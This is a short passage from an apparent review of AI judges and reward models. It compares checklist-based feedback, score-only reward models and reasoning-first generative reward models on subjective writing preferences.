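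*Check Your Work*, by Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, likewise proposes that AI feedback works best when a judge breaks it into a checklist for each prompt instead of giving one opaque score. Reasoning before scoring can also improve a judge. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on preferences about creative and other subjective writing, after removing differences in objective quality. Models that output only a number were right 52.7% of the time, barely above chance. Generative reward models, which write out their reasoning first, were right 81.8% of the time without a fixed list of criteria.

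Extra computation alone doesn't explain that gap either. Reward models with 27 billion parameters did worse than ones with 7 billion, and general-purpose LLMs that reason at length did not beat models trained for the task. But neither Gunjal and colleagues nor Viswanathan and colleagues compared their method with a trained judge that reasons freely, which is the obvious alternative to a rubric. Such a judge might have closed part of the gap without written criteria.
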